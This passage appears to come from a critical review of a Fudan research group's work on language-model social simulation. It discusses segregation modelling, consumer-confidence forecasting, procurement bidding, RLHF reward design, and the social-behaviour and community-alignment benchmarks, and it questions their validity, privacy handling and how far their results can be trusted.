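Three of the rules ended nearer the census figure than the language model, which recovered just over half of the lost segregation. The model was better at matching several groups at once. Its Hispanic–White index rose from 0.500 to 0.577, against 0.608 in the census, and its Asian–White index ended at 0.435, against 0.434. The weighted score and the separate thresholds both produced too much Asian–White segregation. Households in the language-model simulation moved less often as it went on, while the rule-based households kept moving as often as the limits allowed.

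The researchers had built part of this result into the simulation. Each household's profile included an ideal share of neighbours from its own group, based on sociological studies, although the researchers write that the groups' different preferences arose "without any hand-coded preference rule". They also capped how many households could move and how concentrated a group could become. In a smaller test on 218 tracts, segregation rose past the census level without the movement limits. When the prompt did not mention race, the Black–White index fell by 0.033 instead of rising by 0.110.

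The study shows that a language model can apply stated preferences consistently across a whole city. The researchers did not compare a simulated policy with a real one, so the study does not establish that the model can predict the effect of a new railway station or housing policy.

### Forecasting consumer confidence

The group's work on consumer confidence, like the 2024 election forecast, includes predictions of events after the model's training. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, tried to reproduce monthly consumer confidence indices, which summarise households' survey answers about their finances and the economy.

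For the United States, the researchers built 5,000 households from government survey records and added attitudes such as optimism and trust from another survey. Each month, GPT-4o received a household's profile and the economic news available before the survey date. It then estimated how likely the household was to give a positive, neutral or negative answer to each of five questions. The researchers weighted the answers to represent the whole population and combined them with the previous month's official index:

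forecast = λ × last month's index + (1 − λ) × simulated index

They set λ, the weight of the last official figure in each forecast, to 0.4 for the United States, 0.6 for the European Union and 0.7 for Japan.

From January 2020 to March 2026, the simulation had a smaller average error than twelve statistical methods in all three places. In the United States, its average error was 3.45 points, compared with 3.77 for the best statistical method. In Japan the difference was tiny, 1.363 against 1.374. The simulation did especially well around shocks such as the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. However, the researchers put GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff at March 2026, so its training data could have covered all these events.

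They therefore added a US test covering April to June 2026. Their method's average error was 2.74 points, against 3.53 for the best of the twelve alternatives. Repeating the previous month's official index, which none of the alternatives did, would have given an average error of 2.70. Three months are too few to rank the methods reliably.

Zhang and colleagues also list forecasts from the project's public website, which had a lower average error of 1.49 in those three months. The table compares the website's forecasts with simple repetition from September 2025 to June 2026, but only the last three of these ten months fall after the cutoff.

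| Average error | Website forecasts | Repeating last month's index |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| European Union | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Japan | 0.62 | 1.14 |

The simulation clearly added information in Europe and Japan during this period, but not in the United States, where the researchers had the most detailed household data.

In a related test, Zhang and colleagues simulated 300 manufacturing firms to predict the US purchasing managers' index, a monthly survey of business conditions. The test covered 32 months, all after the language model's stated cutoff of October 2023. The average error was 0.892 points, almost the same as the 0.894 from repeating the previous month's figure. The simulation correctly predicted whether the index would rise or fall 58.6% of the time, compared with 51.7% for a measure of market expectations. A version with mechanical thresholds predicted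 the direction correctly 65.5% of the time, but its average error was larger.

### Bidding for drug contracts

Language models are not always the best choice for the agents in a simulation. *ProcureGym* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agent in a simulation of China's national drug purchasing programme. The government promises a large volume of sales to the firms that offer the lowest prices for a drug. A lower bid is more likely to win but earns less on each dose.

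The data covered seven procurement rounds and 325 drugs. The abstract gives the number of firms as 2,267, but this is the number of drug–firm pairs, so a firm that sold several drugs counts more than once. Each agent chose a number a between −1 and 1, which set its price P between its production cost C and the government's maximum price M:

P = C + ½(a + 1)(M − C)

For example, if a firm's cost is 2 yuan and the maximum is 10, choosing a = −0.5 gives a bid of 4 yuan. The lowest bidders win. Firms keep their real production costs secret, so the researchers drew costs from ranges that depended on the type of firm.

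The reinforcement-learning agents bid repeatedly in the same market and learned which prices earned the most profit. The language-model agents, which ran on Qwen3-235B, remembered earlier rounds and explained their decisions. A third group followed fixed rules. The reinforcement-learning agents matched 75% of the real winners, the language-model agents 66% and the rule-based agents 64%. All three predicted prices about equally well.

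Four human experts nevertheless gave the language model's reasoning and its grasp of the situation an average of 4.49 out of 5, and another language model gave 4.72, so an agent can reason plausibly even when it predicts the winner poorly.

### Do the simulations measure real effects?

The same problem applies to a simulated society. Each person may sound realistic while the group has the wrong mix of opinions, or the total may be right because individual errors cancel out. Huang and colleagues report, for instance, that among simulated households, inflation news affects the poorest quarter most and petrol prices affect renters most, but they did not check these findings against the answers of real households. They acknowledge that they mostly tested totals and that the validity of individual behaviour remains an open question.

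Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the language models used in SocioVerse2 may favour English-speaking and Western views. To address this, they base profiles on population data, but they accept that a model playing a person may still decide differently from that person.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) make a second criticism in *The Illusion of Intervention*. They argue that changing one condition in a simulated experiment can also change the people in it. They imagine two fitness coaches talking to a simulated 30-year-old man. The model may play a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, but someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. The man's profile is the same in both cases, but the model fills in the missing details differently.

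Suppose athletes rate every coach 3 out of 5 and other people rate every coach 5, so nobody prefers either coach. If the model plays an athlete 80% of the time with the technical coach and 20% of the time with the general one, the average ratings are 3.4 and 4.6. The general coach appears much better only because a smaller share of its ratings came from athletes.

In a real randomised experiment, the average result under treatment a is

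Σ E[Y | a, X] × P(X | L),

where Y is the person's response, X is the full set of personal traits and L is the part in the written profile. In the simulation, P(X | L) becomes P(X | a, L), because the model also uses the treatment to guess the missing traits.

To detect this, Lin and colleagues gave simulated people different treatments and then asked them about traits that should not change, such as race and citizenship. In one experiment, the treatments were leading statements before a political survey question. In others, an AI assistant praised or criticised a book or film. For most models, the answers about these traits differed between treatments.

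Adding details relevant to the experiment usually reduced the differences, but adding general ones such as income and education sometimes increased them. The estimated treatment effects also shifted as the profiles became more detailed, which suggests that the original estimates were biased. The researchers did not run the same experiments on people, so they could not measure the error in each estimate. They recommend treating simulated experiments as observational studies unless there is evidence against this kind of drift.

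They did not test SocioVerse2, but its branches could have the same problem. Each branch keeps the written profile and past actions fixed, but a new media campaign could still change what the model assumes about anything they leave out. A detailed history may limit this, and asking each branch about fixed traits would be an easy way to check. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this mechanism, but they do state that differences between branches hold only under the model's assumptions and that causal claims about the real world need outside evidence.

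### Privacy, misuse and conditions for use

Wei led the chapter on social simulation in Fudan's 2026 survey *Reclaiming the Value of Deep Thinking*, known as the Blue Book. The chapter sets four conditions for using simulations: the data should match reality, and researchers should disclose uncertainty, comply with privacy rules, and keep records that others can audit.

The group's own work meets these conditions unevenly. SocioVerse2 matches its populations to official statistics where it can, and the Chicago study gives confidence intervals over five runs. The consumer confidence forecasts come from a single run for each region and include no range of likely values. Record-keeping is stronger, since SocioVerse2 saves every prompt and answer, the data behind them and each change to the study, though not the researcher's reasons for a change.

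For SocioVerse, the researchers collected user IDs, posts and counts of likes and comments, then inferred traits that users may never have disclosed, such as religion, income and political views. Neither SocioVerse paper describes asking users for consent. SocioVerse2's population service gives researchers labels and statistical profiles but not the original posts. However, it also lets them look up individual profiles, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed combination of traits could reveal who someone is. They call for continued review as the pool of profiles grows.

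The researchers also warn that others could use the platform to improve misinformation campaigns, or present its results as evidence for discriminatory policies. A propagandist could use branches to find the most persuasive rumour, in the same way that a health agency could use them to find the clearest vaccine announcement. The researchers' safeguards are saved records, points at which a person must approve the next step, and labels showing how each result was produced. These help honest users avoid mistakes and let outsiders check published work. They protect less against dishonest users, who can keep the records private and, because the code is open source, remove the approval steps.

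## Testing social behaviour and community values, 2024–2026

Before testing whether models could represent particular communities, Wei's group worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to score any answer. Training then adjusts the main model to produce answers that score highly.

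People often judge long answers inconsistently, which makes the scores unreliable. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALaRM*, therefore combined the overall score with a score for one quality. They tested several qualities and kept the one that disagreed least often with the overall score. This was factual accuracy for question answering and grammar for translation.

The extra score counts only if the answer is already good. In simplified form, the reward is

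R = h if h < t, and R = h + σ(q) if h ≥ t.

Here h is the overall score, q is the score for the chosen quality, and σ turns q into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers set the threshold t so that about 30% of the untrained model's answers passed. For question answering t was 0.6, so an answer with h = 0.5 earns 0.5, however accurate it is. An answer with h = 0.7 and q = 0 earns 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2.

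GPT-3.5 then compared answers from models trained in different ways. Excluding ties, ALaRM's answers won 59% of comparisons with those from training on the overall score alone, 54% with those from adding the two scores throughout, and 49% with those from training on factual accuracy alone. In translation, ALaRM won 51% to 52% of comparisons with each of the other methods.

ALaRM used the same overall scorer for everyone. Lai and colleagues noted that some people want a concise summary and others a comprehensive one, but treated such differences as a source of inconsistency in the training data. The group's later work tried to measure differences between people directly.

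### Goals and secrets in conversation

Social simulations rely on agents being able to handle ordinary social situations. Mou, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AgentSense*, using scenes from film and television scripts such as *Friends* and *The Social Network*. GPT-4o extracted what each character wanted and what only that character knew. It also replaced recognisable names and places so that models could not rely on memorised plots. The researchers turned the scenes into 245 templates and gave each five different casts, making 1,225 scenarios.

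In one scenario, a man's goal is to respond calmly to flirtatious remarks from Alice Greene. Privately, he knows she likes to flirt, and he wants to avoid embarrassment in front of his friends. When Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, played the scene, the man winked and flirted back, and the judge ruled that he had failed.

Each conversation lasts up to about 15 turns. The researchers then ask the character whether he achieved his goal, and ask the other characters and three outside models the same question. The outside models' majority answer is the main score. Characters also answer multiple-choice questions about each other's private information.

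GPT-4o did best, achieving 88% of its goals and answering 77% of the private-information questions correctly. However, in a sample of 100 questions, it got 62% right before the conversation started. It could often guess the answer from the background, so the 77% overstates how much it learned from the conversation. Llama-2-7b achieved 83% of its goals according to its own reports, but 56% according to the judges. The judges agreed with human verdicts only 74% to 82% of the time, so small differences between the leading models mean little.

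The models were good at cooperation and managing relationships. They were worst at competition and resolving conflicts, which matter when simulating a protest or an election. Most of them also gave away secrets. In 7.4% of templates, the results depended heavily on which characters filled the roles. Some of these scenes involved behaviour such as emotional outbursts, and the researchers suggest that the models' value alignment affected how they played them.

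### Answering surveys as other people

AgentSense's characters are invented, so nobody can check them against real people. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used answers from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, work and inequality. The full collection covers 481,629 respondents, and the main tests used 5,000 of them.

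The model receives a respondent's profile, such as that of a 31-year-old Australian woman with a high-school education, a partner and no religion, and must choose the answers that respondent gave. The models tested were right 33% to 39% of the time, compared with 22% for random guessing. They were generally less accurate for Africans than for Europeans and North Americans.

The researchers did not report how accurate it would have been to always guess the most common answer to each question, so it is unclear how much the profiles helped the models. No model could score 100%, because people with the same profile often give different answers. A group's typical view should be easier to predict than one member's answer.

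### The case for communities

In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) propose aligning models to communities. They argue that a single standard for everyone pushes aside minorities' norms, while a separate model for each person costs too much and most people supply too little data for one. Members of a community tend to share values, and combining their behaviour evens out individual quirks.

Their benchmark uses Reddit, where people discuss subjects in separate communities called subreddits. Suppose someone in a cycling community asks whether to wear a helmet on a five-minute trip, and four members give different answers. The benchmark has four tasks:

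- **Preference identification:** the model reads a profile of the community and chooses the comment its members liked most.
- **Preference distribution prediction:** the model estimates how the community's support divides among the four comments.
- **Community identification:** the model sees the comments and their shares of support, and chooses which of several communities they came from.
- **Community-consistent generation:** the model writes its own reply in the community's style, and three language models compare it with other models' replies.

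CommunityBench contains 12,149 items from 6,919 communities, dating from December 2020 to September 2025. This averages fewer than two items per community, so the benchmark is useful for comparing models overall but cannot reliably measure how well a model represents any one community.

GPT-4o wrote the profiles, summarising each community's values from its 50 most upvoted posts, and the style and opinions of individual discussions from their top 20 comments. A profile that draws on the same discussion as the test question could reveal part of the answer. The paper does not mention removing such overlaps.

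### From votes to preferences

Reddit publishes only a comment's net score (its karma), not its separate upvotes and downvotes. A score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 and 95. For the original post, Reddit also gives the fraction of votes that were upvotes, r. Lin and Wei use r and the comment's score s to estimate its upvotes U and downvotes D. They then smooth the result:

r̂ = (α₀ + U) / (α₀ + β₀ + U + D), where α₀ = rk₀ and β₀ = (1 − r)k₀.

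This adds k₀ imaginary votes to each comment, split in the same proportions as the votes on the post, so that a few real votes do not count too heavily. A comment's share of support is its smoothed number of upvotes, α₀ + U, divided by the total of these numbers for all the comments.

Lin and Wei do not give the value of k₀ or explain exactly how they estimate U and D. The simplest method is to assume that votes on a comment split in the same proportion as votes on the post, which gives U + D = s / (2r − 1). The table applies this to the helmet question, with r = 0.8 and k₀ = 10.

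| Comment | Score | Estimated votes (up, down) | Smoothed upvotes | Share of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No need for a helmet | 60 | 80, 20 | 88 | 50% |
| Only in traffic | 30 | 40, 10 | 48 | 27% |
| Always wear one | 12 | 16, 4 | 24 | 14% |
| A joke about hair | 6 | 8, 2 | 16 | 9% |

Without the imaginary votes, the top comment would have 56% and the joke 6%.

With this method, r̂ is 0.8 for every comment, so the shares depend only on how many votes each comment attracted. A comment with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes would be estimated to have about seven upvotes and two downvotes. The method would therefore miss a comment that split the community, although the second task is meant to capture disagreement.

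The number of votes also depends on timing, as Wei noted in a 2016 study of persuasion, and *CommunityBench* describes no correction for this. People may upvote a comment because it is funny, outsiders can vote, and opinions that moderators delete receive no further votes. Lin and Wei call votes a "scalable proxy" for preferences and suggest adding moderation records and community rules.

### How well the models did

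Lin and Wei tested 17 models, eight of which are shown in the table. "Ranking" measures how well a model ordered the comments by support, with 1 for a perfect order and 0 for no relationship. The style rating is higher for models whose replies won more comparisons.

| Model | Preferred comment | Ranking | Community identified | Style rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 0.15 | 82.3% | 206 |
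| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 0.14 | 84.3% | 256 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 0.11 | 48.5% | 272 |
| Grok-4 | 37.3% | 0.17 | 82.2% | 479 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 0.16 | 60.9% | 238 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 0.08 | 58.7% | −263 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 34.2% | 0.08 | 77.0% | −55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 0.01 | 29.2% | 812 |

The best model chose the preferred comment 40.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing among an average of four options. Lin and Wei write that accuracy rose steadily with model size, but in their results Qwen3-14B beat the larger Qwen3-32B, and Qwen2.5-7B beat Llama3.1-70B, which is ten times its size.

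DeepSeek-R1 was the best at imitating a community's style but among the worst at choosing the comment that community preferred. Evidently, a model can imitate how a community writes but still fail to identify what its members would support.

R1 also had the smallest average error in predicting shares of support (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.113, where 0 is perfect), even though its top-ranked comment was the real favourite only 9.6% of the time. One possible explanation is that R1 often gave every comment the same share, which is rarely far wrong but doesn't identify a favourite. In the helmet example, giving each comment 25% would score about 0.07.

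High scores for identifying communities are also misleading. When Lin and Wei removed the information about support, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%, and most models kept at least 85%. The text alone was usually enough to identify the community, just as mentions of gears and brakes would identify a cycling community. Lin and Wei conclude that most models rely on such surface clues and that only a few show signs of reasoning about preferences.

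Accuracy fell in communities with fewer subscribers, which Lin and Wei link to having less data about them. Small communities also cast fewer votes, which probably makes the benchmark's "correct" answers less reliable and may explain some of the drop. Either way, the result weakens the case for community-level alignment as a remedy for neglected minorities, because the method currently works worst for the smallest groups.

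Lin and Wei then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on their community data and tested it on *SocioBench*. It predicted survey answers more accurately than the original model did when given each respondent's demographic profile. In most subjects, it also did better than a method that supplied past statements from SocioVerse users with the same demographic labels, although that method was better on social inequality. The training may have taught the model about communities, or simply given it practice at choosing between opinions. Training another copy on the same questions with the community profiles shuffled would help separate the two explanations, but Lin and Wei don't report doing this.

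### Predicting norms and acting on them

Suppose a model correctly predicts that the cyclists will favour the comment against helmets, and a new member then asks it for advice. It could repeat the group's answer, explain the group's view alongside the safety evidence, or recommend a helmet. A model could do any of these and still score perfectly on preference identification. Three of the four tasks test only whether a model recognises a community's preferences. In the fourth, the model writes a reply, but the judging models are instructed to assess only its style and tone.

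A correct prediction also doesn't show how the model reached it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models' decisions with those of organisations. In one field, models were about equally accurate in their final decisions, even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's way of deciding. Similarly, a model might choose the cyclists' favourite comment because it is witty and would be popular anywhere. Lin and Wei found that more detailed information about a community improved accuracy, which suggests that models do use that information. Giving them the wrong community's profile would be a stronger test.

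The difference matters most when a norm is harmful. A health agency might want to simulate how a forum that praises extreme dieting would react to a warning. The simulation would need to reproduce the forum's views, but an assistant that adopted them could injure people.

Lin and Wei argue that imposing a single set of values also does harm, but they give no rule for handling harmful or disputed norms. Their instructions for writing replies tell the model to reflect the group's values and "avoid unsafe content", so what counts as unsafe depends on the model.

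Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, offer a different approach to disputed questions. They distinguish three ways for a model to reflect a variety of values:

- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model's answers vary in the same proportions as those of a chosen population.
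- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies fitting a model to a group or culture as steerable pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that gives only one reasonable answer may choose it arbitrarily or with bias. An Overton-pluralistic model would tell the new cyclist why many members skip helmets on short trips and why others always wear them. It would not present extreme dieting as an option if that view fell outside the reasonable range.

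This approach handles disputed norms better than following the majority of a community, but somebody still has to decide what is reasonable. The dieting forum's harmful advice passes the test if the forum decides, while the developer's values again limit every community if the model's developer does. The two approaches could also work together. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies an opening for research on Overton pluralism within particular groups. A model that could predict how opinion divides among cyclists could describe the disagreement more fairly.

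### Wei's public statements on AI safety

Chinese-language web searches found no talk or interview in which Wei discusses AI safety, risk or regulation. The abstract of Wei's January 2025 talk, MBZUAI's *From Individual to Society* (2025), covers social simulation and mentions none of these subjects. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a Fudan report on the risks of superintelligence, Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰) and colleagues (2026) list Wei as a science adviser, not an author, and attribute no view to Wei.
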